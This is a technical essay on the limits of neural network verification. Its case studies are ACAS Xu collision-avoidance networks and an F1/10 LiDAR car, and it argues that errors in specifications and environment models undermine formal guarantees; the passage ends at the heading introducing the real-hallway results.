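# Specification and environment-model error as the limit on neural network guarantees

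## What a neural network verifier proves and what it assumes

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves. It covers an infinite range of inputs at once, rather than the finite list that testing checks, and tries either to prove that every output is acceptable or to find an input whose output is not. It is mainly for people who build aircraft, cars and other machines in which a rare failure that testing missed could kill someone.

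The first verification method dates from 2001 and handled only very simple networks. Verifiers became able to handle networks of practical interest around 2017, and an annual competition has compared the available tools since 2020.

A neural network verifier proves statements about a formula for the network, a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. People choose these sets, and their written descriptions of them are usually approximate. For a machine that moves, they also write a model of its sensors and physics. The verifier may fail to prove a true statement, or it may correctly prove a statement about a description that does not match the machine. How much risk comes from each failure matters when deciding whether to work on better solvers or better descriptions.

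### Networks and properties

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each and applies a simple function to the results. The most important such function in verification is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, calls a network a ReLU network if every layer applies either this function or none.

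A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Once we fix which ReLUs are active (passing their input through) and which are inactive (returning zero), the rest is linear algebra, but n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no exact method is likely to be fast on every network.

A specification, or property, has the form

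x ∈ C ⇒ f(x) ∈ S,

where f is the network, C is the input region and S is the safe set of outputs. The best-known example is local robustness. There C contains every image that differs from a particular photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and S contains the outputs that give the original label the highest score.

Bollig explains why nobody proves that a classifier is correct. For an animal classifier, the proof would need a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog, and anyone who had that definition would hardly need the network. People prove robustness as a substitute because they can define it mathematically.

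Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, observe that a specification's input region should cover the inputs a network will receive in operation, but that in most cases this set has no precise definition. The usual practice is to use the union of small regions around the training examples. That union can leave out inputs the network will receive and include inputs it never will.

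### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when that property is false of the mathematical object it analyses. A complete, or exact, verifier is sound and, given enough time, either proves the property or returns a real counterexample. An incomplete verifier is also sound, but it may return "unknown".

The "unknown" result comes from over-approximation. An incomplete verifier computes a set that contains every output the network can produce, and usually some it cannot. If this set fits inside the safe set, the real outputs do too. If part of it falls outside, the result is "unknown", because the verifier cannot determine whether that part contains any real outputs. Solver imprecision means that some true properties stay unproved because the bounds are too loose.

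(Usage varies. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property, whether or not it is sound. On that definition even a crude search for counterexamples is complete, provided it returns "true" whenever it comes up empty.)

Complete verifiers use a few techniques. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers look for numbers that satisfy a logical formula describing a counterexample, and if no such numbers exist, the property is true. MILP (mixed-integer linear programming) turns each ReLU into linear inequalities plus a yes-or-no variable for whether it is active, and gives these to an optimisation program. Branch and bound computes quick-to-compute bounds on the whole problem and, where they are too loose, splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds those. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear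 Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) showed that earlier SMT methods were special cases of branch and bound, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) extends this result to today's leading complete tools.

Verifiers have been applied to increasingly large networks. The networks in *Reluplex* had 300 ReLUs each. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, handled networks with more than 100,000. The benchmarks that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* include an image network with 138 million parameters, and the best entrants combined branch and bound with fast bound computation on graphics processors.

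Tjeng and colleagues noted that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. One benchmark from the 2026 competition gives some idea of how often verifiers run out of time. Its proposer ran the competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, all trained to make robustness provable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, the tool timed out on 2,994 properties, or about 5%. On the worst of the six networks, it timed out on 14%.

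Soundness is also proved for an algorithm, and the program that implements it can have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Ladner and colleagues still counted results that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample: 94 from the tool in fourth place, 955 from an early prototype, and one from the winner.

### A worked example

Take a network with one input, one output and three ReLUs:

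f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2).

The property is that f(x) ≤ 1.5 for every x in [0, 2], which is easy to check by hand. Between 0 and 1, only the first term is active, so f(x) = x. Between 1 and 2, the second term cancels any further growth, so f(x) = 1. The true range is therefore [0, 1], and the property holds with a margin of 0.5.

Interval arithmetic, which needs about the least compute of any sound method, bounds each term separately and combines the extremes. On [0, 2] the first term lies in [0, 2], the second lies in [0, 1], and the third is always 0, so the output lies between 0 − 1 and 2 − 0, which is [−1, 2]. The upper bound of 2 exceeds 1.5, so the method fails to prove the property. The bound is loose because it pairs the largest value of the first term, which needs x = 2, with the smallest value of the second, which needs x ≤ 1.

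Branch and bound repairs this by cutting the region, first at 1 and then at 1.5:

| Piece of the region | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Bounds on f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | unknown, split at 1 |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0 | [0, 1] | proved |
| [1, 2] | [1, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | unknown, split at 1.5 |
| [1, 1.5] | [1, 1.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1.5] | proved |
| [1.5, 2] | [1.5, 2] | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1.5] | proved |

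The proved pieces cover the whole region, so the property is true.

A verifier needs fewer splits when its bounds are tighter. On [0, 2] the first ReLU is always active and the third is always inactive, so f(x) = x − ReLU(x − 1), and only the remaining ReLU can be either active or inactive. For any slope a between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least a·z, so f(x) ≤ x − a(x − 1). Setting a = 0 gives an upper bound of 2, no better than before, but a = 1 gives exactly 1, which completes the proof without splitting. Much of a modern verifier's effectiveness comes from finding good slopes automatically.

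An MILP solver instead writes z = x − 1 for the unsettled ReLU's input and y for its output. It adds a variable b that must be 0 or 1, and imposes y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z + 1 − b and y ≤ b. Setting b = 1 forces y = z, the active case, and b = 0 forces y = 0. Maximising x − y under these constraints gives 1 again.

Suppose the range [0, 2] is wrong and the real input can reach 3. Then f(3) = 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, and the property fails, as it does for every input above 2.5. Each of the methods above gave a correct result about [0, 2]. No computation on that region can reveal the problem, however tight its bounds, because it doesn't use the values of f for inputs above 2. A complete verifier would quickly find the violation on [0, 3], but someone must first know that the input can reach 3.

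### Networks in a feedback loop

Many of the networks people most want to verify are controllers, whose output changes their next input. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates work on a network alone from work on specifications about the states of a plant, the physical system under control. Closed-loop verification proves properties of the network and plant together over time. It has an annual competition, and Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report the latest round in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

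The usual method, which Everett (2021) describes in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, starts from a set of possible initial states, computes the set of all states the system could occupy one step later (the reachable set), and repeats. Exact reachable sets generally take too much computation, so tools compute larger sets that contain them, called over-approximations. If no over-approximation contains a forbidden state, the exact sets don't either. But each step starts from the previous over-approximation, so its error carries forward.

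The toy network shows how fast this happens. Suppose the state x starts anywhere in [0, 2] and the next state is 0.5x + f(x). The exact reachable set is [0, 2] at every step, but interval arithmetic without splitting gives [−1, 3] after one step and [−2.5, 5.5] after two. Everett reports the same effect on a standard test system with a ten-neuron controller, measuring error as the excess area of the computed set over the area that sampled trajectories filled. A method that bounded the network and the physics separately took 0.02 seconds and had an error of about 650,000. The tightest method analysed them together and split the starting set, which reduced the error to 12 but took 670 seconds.

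All of this assumes an environment model, which is a formal description of everything outside the network. In Everett's version, known matrices determine how the state changes and what the sensor readings are, and the noise stays within known limits. The observation model is the part that gives the sensor readings in each state. In the toy loop, the whole environment model is the number 0.5. If the real value is 0.8, a system that starts at 2 moves to 2.6, where the network outputs 1.6 and violates the limit that the proof established for all time.

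### Abstract and operational guarantees

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) explain how a proof about a model can establish a fact about a real cyber-physical system, in which software controls a physical process. They distinguish the real system w, the environment e in which it operates, a model m of the system, and the offline material d (such as training data and calibration logs) used in the design.

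An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of the model and the offline material, (m, d). A theorem prover or a reachability tool can establish it without reference to any particular machine. An operational guarantee G is a falsifiable statement about the real system in its environment, (w, e). An assumption A is a condition on all four together, u = (w, e, m, d), and it must be possible for it to be true and possible for it to be false. Writing ⊨ for "satisfies", the link is

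(m, d ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

They give "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption that involves all four parts. It means that the data the real system receives in operation follow the same distribution as the data its designers used.

For the toy network, Ĝ is the theorem that f(x) ≤ 1.5 on [0, 2]. G is the claim that the installed device never outputs more than 1.5. A is the condition that real inputs stay within [0, 2] and that the device computes f. A verifier checks Ĝ but cannot check A.

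The proof shows only that A implies G, so G can still hold when A fails. For example, an input of 2.3 violates the assumption, but the output is a harmless 1.3. When A fails, the proof no longer gives a reason to believe G, and whether harm follows depends on facts the proof does not cover. Finding a false assumption is therefore weaker evidence that the system is unsafe than a crash would be, but it puts the burden of proof back on whoever claims the system is safe.

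Li and colleagues read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance (checking systems while they run), and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They tagged each assumption by subject, often with more than one tag. Modelling assumptions, mostly about how the system is abstracted and whether the model is valid, made up 53.8% of the tags, while sensing and perception together made up 8.5%.

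Safety was the most common guarantee, but Li and colleagues found perception assumptions less prominent behind safety guarantees than behind guarantees of feasibility or performance. This is surprising, because a car that misses an obstacle will not brake for it. Assumptions about sensing were also sparse, even where a guarantee depended directly on measurement quality. As a good example, they cite one paper whose safety guarantee holds if at most k measurements go missing in every window of m. Assumptions about the neural networks themselves were rare and typically concerned properties from training, such as a limit on how sharply the output can change with the input. Most authors treated the network as an ordinary smooth function in the model.

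These numbers depend on how the papers were tagged, which is a matter of judgement. Li and colleagues concede that their broad "abstraction" tag may have included assumptions that belonged under sensing or perception. Published papers also have page limits and may leave out checks that an engineering team made. The survey is decent evidence that the literature seldom states these conditions explicitly, but much weaker evidence about what happens in industry.

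### Where error can enter

Between the verifier's output and a safe machine there are at least seven places for error:

- Solver bounds: the over-approximation is too loose, or time runs out, and a true property stays unproved.
- Arithmetic: most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed program rounds at every step.
- The property: the safe set is not what people needed. Perhaps the equipment downstream of the toy network fails at 0.9, and 1.5 was never the right limit.
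- The input region: real inputs fall outside it, like the 3 above.
- The observation model: the measured quantity stays within [0, 2], but the sensor can read 0.6 too high, so the network receives 2.6 and outputs 1.6.
- The dynamics: the model of how the state changes is wrong, as when 0.5 should be 0.8.
- The operating domain, meaning the conditions for which people intend the system and its guarantee: 0.5 may be right in warm weather and 0.8 in cold, and someone runs the machine in January.

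The last five are modelling error, a mismatch between the real system and the descriptions used in the proof. Arithmetic does not fit neatly into either group, because the mismatch there is between the network's formula and the program that implements it.

When loose bounds prevent a sound verifier from proving a property, it returns "unknown", so the engineers know that they have no proof. A modelling error gives no such warning, because the verifier returns "proved" just as it would if the model were right.

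A solver that cannot handle a realistic description of a system gives people a reason to write a simpler one, and the 2026 competition benchmarks contain several examples. One replaces the equations of motion of a quadrotor drone with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, which removes the trigonometric functions. Another, taken from database software, replaces a tree of networks with a single larger one, because verifiers handle switching between networks poorly. A third checks that an object classifier is robust to camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. These benchmarks exist to compare solvers, and their proposers do not offer them as safety cases. But an engineer with a deadline and a verifier that keeps returning "unknown" is presumably tempted to make similar simplifications. If the engineer does so, the solver's limitation becomes an error in the model,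 which the verifier's result does not reveal.

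## Aircraft collision avoidance: networks that meet their properties and still allow collisions

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and advises them to climb or descend. ACAS X is a family of systems being developed to replace it, and ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, gives turn advisories. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities, and computed a score for every advisory at every point on a grid of states. The resulting table takes up more than 2 GB, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

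Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. The prototype that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 takes up less than 3 MB and has seven inputs:

- ρ, the distance in feet to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the heading of the system's own aircraft (the ownship)
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- v_own, the ownship's speed in feet per second
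- v_int, the intruder's speed in feet per second
- τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation
- a_prev, the previous advisory

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each takes the other five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 ReLUs and outputs a score for each of five advisories. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (COC), weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5° per second), and strong left and strong right (3° per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

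### What the 2017 proofs established

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, and two of them show what such properties are like. Property φ3 requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network does not advise COC. With angles in radians, counted anticlockwise:

One property requires that "clear of conflict" (COC) not have the lowest score when the intruder is between 1500 and 1800 feet away (ρ), its bearing from the ownship's heading (θ) is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, its heading relative to the ownship's (ψ) is at least 3.10 radians, the ownship's speed (v_own) is at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's speed (v_int) is at least 960 feet per second.

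Property φ5 requires that if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn:

The property requires "strong right" to have the lowest score whenever the inputs fall within certain ranges. The intruder is 250 to 400 feet away (ρ), at an angle of 0.2 to 0.4 radians from the ownship's heading (θ), and its own heading relative to the ownship's is between −π and −π + 0.005 radians (ψ). The ownship flies at 100 to 400 feet per second (v_own) and the intruder at 0 to 400 feet per second (v_int).

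The Reluplex solver proved property φ3 for 42 networks in about eight hours, and φ5 for the one network it applies to in just over five hours.

Neither φ3 nor φ5 implies that the aircraft stay apart. A near mid-air collision, as defined for this system, means that the aircraft have lost vertical separation and are less than 500 ft apart horizontally. In φ3, they start at most 1,800 ft apart and close at more than 1,900 ft/s, so they meet in under a second. A strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 22 ft in that time. If they are at the same altitude, they will pass within 200 ft of each other whatever the network advises. Property φ5 applies to the network for τ = 0 and to distances of at most 400 ft, so every state in its input region is already a near mid-air collision.

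A network that failed these checks would still be alarming, and Katz and colleagues did not present the checks as a proof of safety. They listed proving actual collision avoidance as future work.

Two of the ten properties were false. φ2 requires that COC never be the worst advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested. They report that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so the mistake was in the property. φ8 also failed, and its counterexample showed a real disagreement with the lookup table, to be fixed by retraining.

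The networks suited exact solvers because they were small enough for a complete answer to be feasible but too hard for general-purpose tools. The optimisation program Gurobi solved three of eight simple test queries with a four-hour limit, and none of the four SMT solvers solved more than two. The networks also had a serious application and came with a list of properties, some true and some false, that anyone could use to compare tools.

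People still test networks against these ten properties. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report includes 186 queries about them, each with a limit of 116 seconds. In 2017, φ1 alone took more than four days of computing and still timed out on four networks. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) tests φ2, which its proposers found they did not need. It also describes the unsafe outcome as COC being the best advisory, whereas the original described it as COC being the worst. This reverses the meaning, though it may be only a slip of wording.

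### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the 45 networks keep two aircraft apart. They made the problem as easy as they reasonably could by assuming perfect sensors, an ownship that follows each advisory exactly and immediately, an intruder that flies in a straight line, and constant speeds for both aircraft. A real system would have to handle much more, but it should at least be safe under these ideal conditions.

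An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the range of the system. The ownship may fly at 100 to 1,200 ft/s and the intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s, which are the ranges the networks were trained for. The method then works as follows:

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the network. This is state quantization. The network now has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can simply run it on each of them, with no reasoning about ReLUs.
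2. Divide all near mid-air collisions into pieces. With steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5°, there are 1,267,200 pieces.
3. For each piece, compute the exact set of states one second earlier. This is possible because the motion over one second at a fixed turn rate is linear.
4. Run the networks on every grid state in that set, and keep only the states where they would give the advisory that leads to the collision.
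5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. If no earlier states remain, the quantized system cannot reach that piece. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, the search has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.
6. Replay that path on the original networks without rounding. If they avoid the collision, make the grid finer and start again.

Bak and Tran prove that this procedure ends either with a proof that the quantized system is safe or with a collision in the original system. On a server with 128 virtual processors, it usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. They describe four:

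| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The ownship had already cleared the intruder's path, and the system turned it back in |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The system kept ordering a right turn in the final seconds, when stopping the turn would probably have avoided the collision |
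| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision |

Some of these are more worrying than others. The first three involve an intruder flying at about the speed of sound, which is within the stated operating range but must be rare in civil airspace. The third counts as a near mid-air collision by less than 2 ft. The second is also worrying because there would have been no collision without the system.

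The fourth seems the most relevant in practice, since a small drone and a turboprop could easily fly at those speeds. Bak and Tran offer a likely explanation. When the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, θ jumps from −π to π, although both values describe the same direction, and the advisory switched at exactly that point.

In the first, second and fourth cases the aircraft were at the same altitude, and Reluplex had proved φ3 for every network involved. The collisions happened because the properties covered only single advisories, while safety depends on a sequence of them. The 2017 proofs were correct, and no error in the sensor or pilot model contributed to the collisions.

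Ordinary simulation can find some of these failures, but inefficiently. In batches of 1.5 million random encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when they were converging vertically. In all 150 million same-altitude simulations, no ownship flying faster than 452 ft/s collided, but the backward search found a same-altitude collision at 882 ft/s.

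Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which the networks are safe. With the ownship restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, they proved the quantized system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s it was unsafe, as the third collision shows. The safe range starts at roughly 1,100 km/h, which is faster than an airliner cruises, so few unmanned aircraft could use the guarantee. The proof also covers only a system that rounds its inputs, so they suggest building that rounding into the aircraft.

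### How far the assumptions can stretch

Fixing the speeds makes a proof much easier. When Bak and Tran set the ownship to 200 ft/s and the intruder to 185 ft/s, they proved the quantized system safe in 61 seconds. They took both speeds from *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, in which Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) asked how much such a proof depends on its assumptions about how the aircraft move.

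Parts of ACAS X were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source systems inspired by it, HorizontalCAS for turns and VerticalCAS for climbs and descents. They divided the possible states into cells and used a verifier to find every advisory a network could give somewhere in each cell. They assumed any of these advisories could occur anywhere in the cell, and computed which cells the aircraft could reach next. For HorizontalCAS this took 14.8 billion verifier queries and 227 CPU-hours.

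A parameter δ sets how far the aircraft may depart from ideal motion. In HorizontalCAS it is a turn rate in degrees per second. For example, the ownship's turn rate is between 1.5 − δ and 1.5 + δ after a weak left advisory, and between −δ and δ after COC. The intruder's turn rate is also between −δ and δ, so it flies straight when δ = 0.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved that if the intruder cannot turn (δ = 0), the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 ft apart, about twice the required distance. When they increased δ, the intruder's maximum turn rate, slightly, the reachable set included a near mid-air collision, so they could no longer guarantee safety. They then retrained the networks with a lower penalty for issuing alerts. The new networks alert more often, and are proved safe for δ = 0.2° per second. The decision process used to generate the table, however, allows the intruder to turn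 at up to 1° per second, five times as fast.

VerticalCAS did better. There δ is an acceleration in ft/s², and the aircraft must be at least 100 ft apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation:

| δ (ft/s²) | Proved vertical separation (ft) | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | yes |
| 2 | 215 | yes |
| 4 | 113 | yes |
| 5 | 101 | yes |
| 6 | 12 | not proved |

All of these results assume that the intruder stays in level flight and that the pilot responds immediately. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, an earlier paper on the vertical system, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) allowed the pilot to follow any advisory from the last three seconds, and the guarantee no longer held. They explain that a collision could happen when the ownship is slightly below the intruder and the system advises it to descend, but the pilot is still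 climbing and passes above the intruder. The system then changes its advice to "climb" just as the pilot starts to follow the old advice to descend. The cycle can repeat until the aircraft collide.

Their solution was a rule outside the network that prevents the system from reversing its advice more than once. With that rule, the proof holds despite the three-second delay.

A faster solver did not change this finding. The earlier paper used Reluplex, which took 175 CPU-hours to run 32.8 million queries. The later one used ReluVal, which took 5.54 CPU-hours to run 52.5 million. That is about 50 times faster per query, though the comparison is inexact because the networks and cells differed somewhat. The three-second delay still removed the guarantee, and the same rule restored it.

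### A bound on the probability of collision

If a collision is possible at all, a reachability proof fails, however unlikely the sequence of events. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, instead computed an upper bound on the probability of a near mid-air collision. (This is Sydney Katz. Guy Katz is the first author of *Reluplex*.)

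They again divided the states into cells. Let A(c) be the set of advisories the network can give somewhere in cell c, and T(c′ | c, a) the probability of moving to cell c′ after advisory a. The bound for each cell is

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ T(c′ | c, a) P(c′),

where the sum runs over the possible next cells, and P is 1 for any cell that contains a near mid-air collision. Both steps are pessimistic. The formula takes the worst advisory in the cell, and T assigns the whole probability of each outcome to the worst cell that the outcome could lead to. The true probability under the dynamics model therefore can't be higher than P.

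For VerticalCAS, 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the highest bound over all starting states was 0.0605, which occurred when both aircraft were descending fast and the intruder was about 660 ft below the ownship. When both started in level flight, the bound was 0.0473. These bounds are for the least favourable starting states and do not measure how often aircraft get into them.

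The dynamics model is less idealised than those above. Each second, the intruder accelerates at −g/8, 0 or g/8 with equal probability, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The ownship follows its previous advisory, so it responds to a new one after a short delay. If the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, the ownship accelerates upwards at g/3 with probability 0.5, upwards at g/2 with probability 0.3, and downwards at g/3 with probability 0.2. The downward case allows for pilots who do the opposite of what the system advises.

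The model draws these accelerations independently each second, so five straight seconds of wrong-way flying have a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. A pilot who has misheard an advisory will probably keep making the same mistake for several seconds, so such runs could be much more common in reality. In that case, 0.0605 would still be a correct bound for the model, but the real risk could be higher. Sydney Katz and colleagues plan to test other models of how aircraft respond.

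### Telling loose bounds from wrong assumptions

Some failed proofs had nothing to do with the property or the assumptions. Before running the full system, Sydney Katz and colleagues tried a simplified version in which the intruder always descends at 90 ft/s. They kept the networks and the dynamics model the same and made the cells progressively smaller where it mattered:

| Number of cells | Time (seconds) | Proved bound on collision probability |
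|---|---|---|
| 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

Every probability is at most 1, so the first two runs established nothing. The last run gave a useful guarantee for the same system under the same assumptions, so the difference came entirely from solver imprecision, which more computing reduced. The full analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores, and Sydney Katz and colleagues expect a longer run to tighten the 0.0605 bound as well.

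Julian and Kochenderfer had the same problem when they gave both aircraft in HorizontalCAS equal speeds. The over-approximation let the intruder come closer than it really could, and the error accumulated until the reachable set included a collision. They could not prove safety, which they attribute to loose bounds. They also trained the HorizontalCAS networks on x and y coordinates instead of distances and angles, which gave poor bounds.

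Other failures are harder to classify. The 1,046 ft guarantee may have disappeared because a slightly turning intruder really can cause a collision, or because the larger range of motion made the bounds too loose. Julian and Kochenderfer propose both smaller cells and more robust networks as remedies. Retraining helped, which suggests that the networks had little safety margin but does not rule out loose bounds. The evidence of a real problem is better for the three-second delay, because Julian and Kochenderfer can describe the sequence of events that leads to the collision.

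The most reliable test is Bak and Tran's last step, replaying a collision on the original networks. If the collision still occurs, loose bounds cannot be the cause. Overly harsh assumptions in the replay still could be, but Bak and Tran chose the most favourable ones they could. Their collisions therefore suggest that the networks were at fault and that the properties were too weak to detect it.

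### Later work on collision avoidance

A one-step property can guarantee safety over time if it comes from a proof about the whole system. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from a control envelope, a set of permitted actions for each state. They prove in a logic for physical systems that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe for unlimited time. A neural network verifier then only has to check that the network always chooses a permitted action. The method proved vertical collision avoidance networks safe in some scenarios and exhaustively listed the unsafe regions in others. This deals with the weakness of properties like φ3, though the envelope still depends on a model of how the aircraft move.

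The environment model usually assumes a cooperative intruder. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) point out that earlier analyses of ACAS X severely restricted the intruder's manoeuvres, which limits how far the resulting guarantees apply to real flights. They treated the encounter as a game against an intruder that can change course, and proved that the ownship has a winning strategy. Their proof covers mathematical models of the advisories, not the neural networks.

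Nobody seems to have published a closed-loop proof for the original 45 networks in 2025 or 2026. A recent approach by Christensen and colleagues combines a network with a small table, called a safety net, that stores the original lookup table's advisory for every grid point where the network disagrees with it. The combined system matches the lookup table at every grid point and takes up far less memory, almost 1,000 times less for the horizontal system. This removes the errors that compression introduced, at least on the grid, but the specification is now the lookup table itself. If the table's advice leads to a collision, the combined system will give the same advice.

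The assumptions about other aircraft have changed less. Christensen and colleagues hold both aircraft at 200 ft/s in the horizontal system. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) uses VerticalCAS as a case study in showing that tests cover a system's whole operating domain, and models the intruder as flying level.

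## A racing car whose verified controllers hit the walls

Bak and Tran's aircraft collided even with perfect sensors and ideal motion, and the verified properties were too weak to rule that out. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) proved a much stronger property, that a small car with a neural network controller would keep away from the walls of a hallway for a whole run. In a real hallway, the car hit the walls in most runs with two of the verified controllers, because its laser sensor did not behave as modeled.

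### The car and its models

The car is a one-tenth-scale model from the F1/10 racing competition. In this study its only sensor is a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, or rays. A full scan has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart. The network takes in some of these distances ten times a second and each time outputs a steering angle δ between −15 and 15 degrees. The throttle u stays constant.

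For the car's motion, Ivanov and colleagues used a bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel. The car has a position (x, y), a speed v and a heading θ, which change as follows:

- ẋ = v cos θ and ẏ = v sin θ, so the car moves in the direction it points.
- v̇ = −c_a v + c_a c_m (u − c_h), where measurements on the car gave c_a = 1.633, c_m = 0.2 and c_h = 4. At the throttle setting of u = 16, the speed levels off at 0.2 × (16 − 4) = 2.4 m/s.
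- θ̇ = v tan δ / (l_f + l_r), where l_f and l_r are the distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear, 0.225 m each.

The usual version of this model also has a slip angle, the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. Ivanov and colleagues set it to zero because its formula contains an arctangent, which most verification tools do not support. This simplification apparently did little harm, since slip is small at low speeds and they saw no significant loss of predictive power.

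The LiDAR model calculates each reading from geometry. If a wall is at perpendicular distance d and a ray makes an angle φ with the perpendicular, the reading is d / cos φ. Near a corner, a ray can reach any of four walls, and each wall has its own formula. The model caps readings at 5 m because the LiDAR unit was unreliable beyond that, and a ray that meets no obstacle gives a reading of 5 m.

This model is hard to verify. When a ray is almost parallel to a wall, a tiny change in heading changes the reading a lot. If the wall is 0.75 m away, the reading is 4.32 m for a ray at 80° from the perpendicular and 4.79 m at 81°. A verifier also works with a set of possible car positions, and a ray may hit different walls from different positions. The verifier then has to follow each possibility separately, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

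### The proof

Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 controllers that use 21 rays. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions in a simulator and learns from rewards. Each step without a crash earned 10 points, minus a steering penalty of 0.05δ² (except in turns), and a crash lost 100 points. They included the steering penalty partly because smooth steering is easier to verify. They trained six controllers with the DDPG algorithm (deep deterministic policy gradient) and six with TD3, a later variant meant to train more stably. Each network had two hidden layers of either 64 or 128 neurons.

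The property is that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway stays at least 0.3 m from both walls for 7 seconds. That is long enough to take a right-angled turn and reach roughly the middle of the next hallway.

Ivanov and colleagues used their tool Verisig, which rewrites the network as a hybrid system (one that mixes continuous motion with jumps between modes) and combines it with the models of the car and sensor. A second program, Flow*, then computes over-approximations of the states the car can reach. To keep these tight, they cut the 20 cm starting range into 40 pieces of 0.5 cm and verified each separately. If that failed, they tried pieces of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm, where they gave up after ten hours. One of the 64-neuron controllers took an average of 4,731 seconds per 0.5 cm piece, or about 53 hours of computing for all 40.

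Verisig spent only about 10% of the verification time on the network and the rest on the models of the car and especially the LiDAR. It could handle up to around 40 LiDAR rays, less than 4% of a full scan. With 41 rays and a 64-neuron network, it finished 98 of 100 pieces, and it could not verify any controller with 61 rays.

Other tools could not handle the LiDAR model. Its developers proposed the car as a benchmark for a 2020 verification competition, but ttj suggested in the forum thread *2020 Benchmark Proposal* leaving it out that year because probably only Verisig could analyse it.

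*Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, cut the time for one proof about this car from 52,021 seconds to 3,411, mainly through tighter bounds on the network. But the faster proof still assumes a hallway in which every ray returns to the sensor.

### What happened in the real hallway

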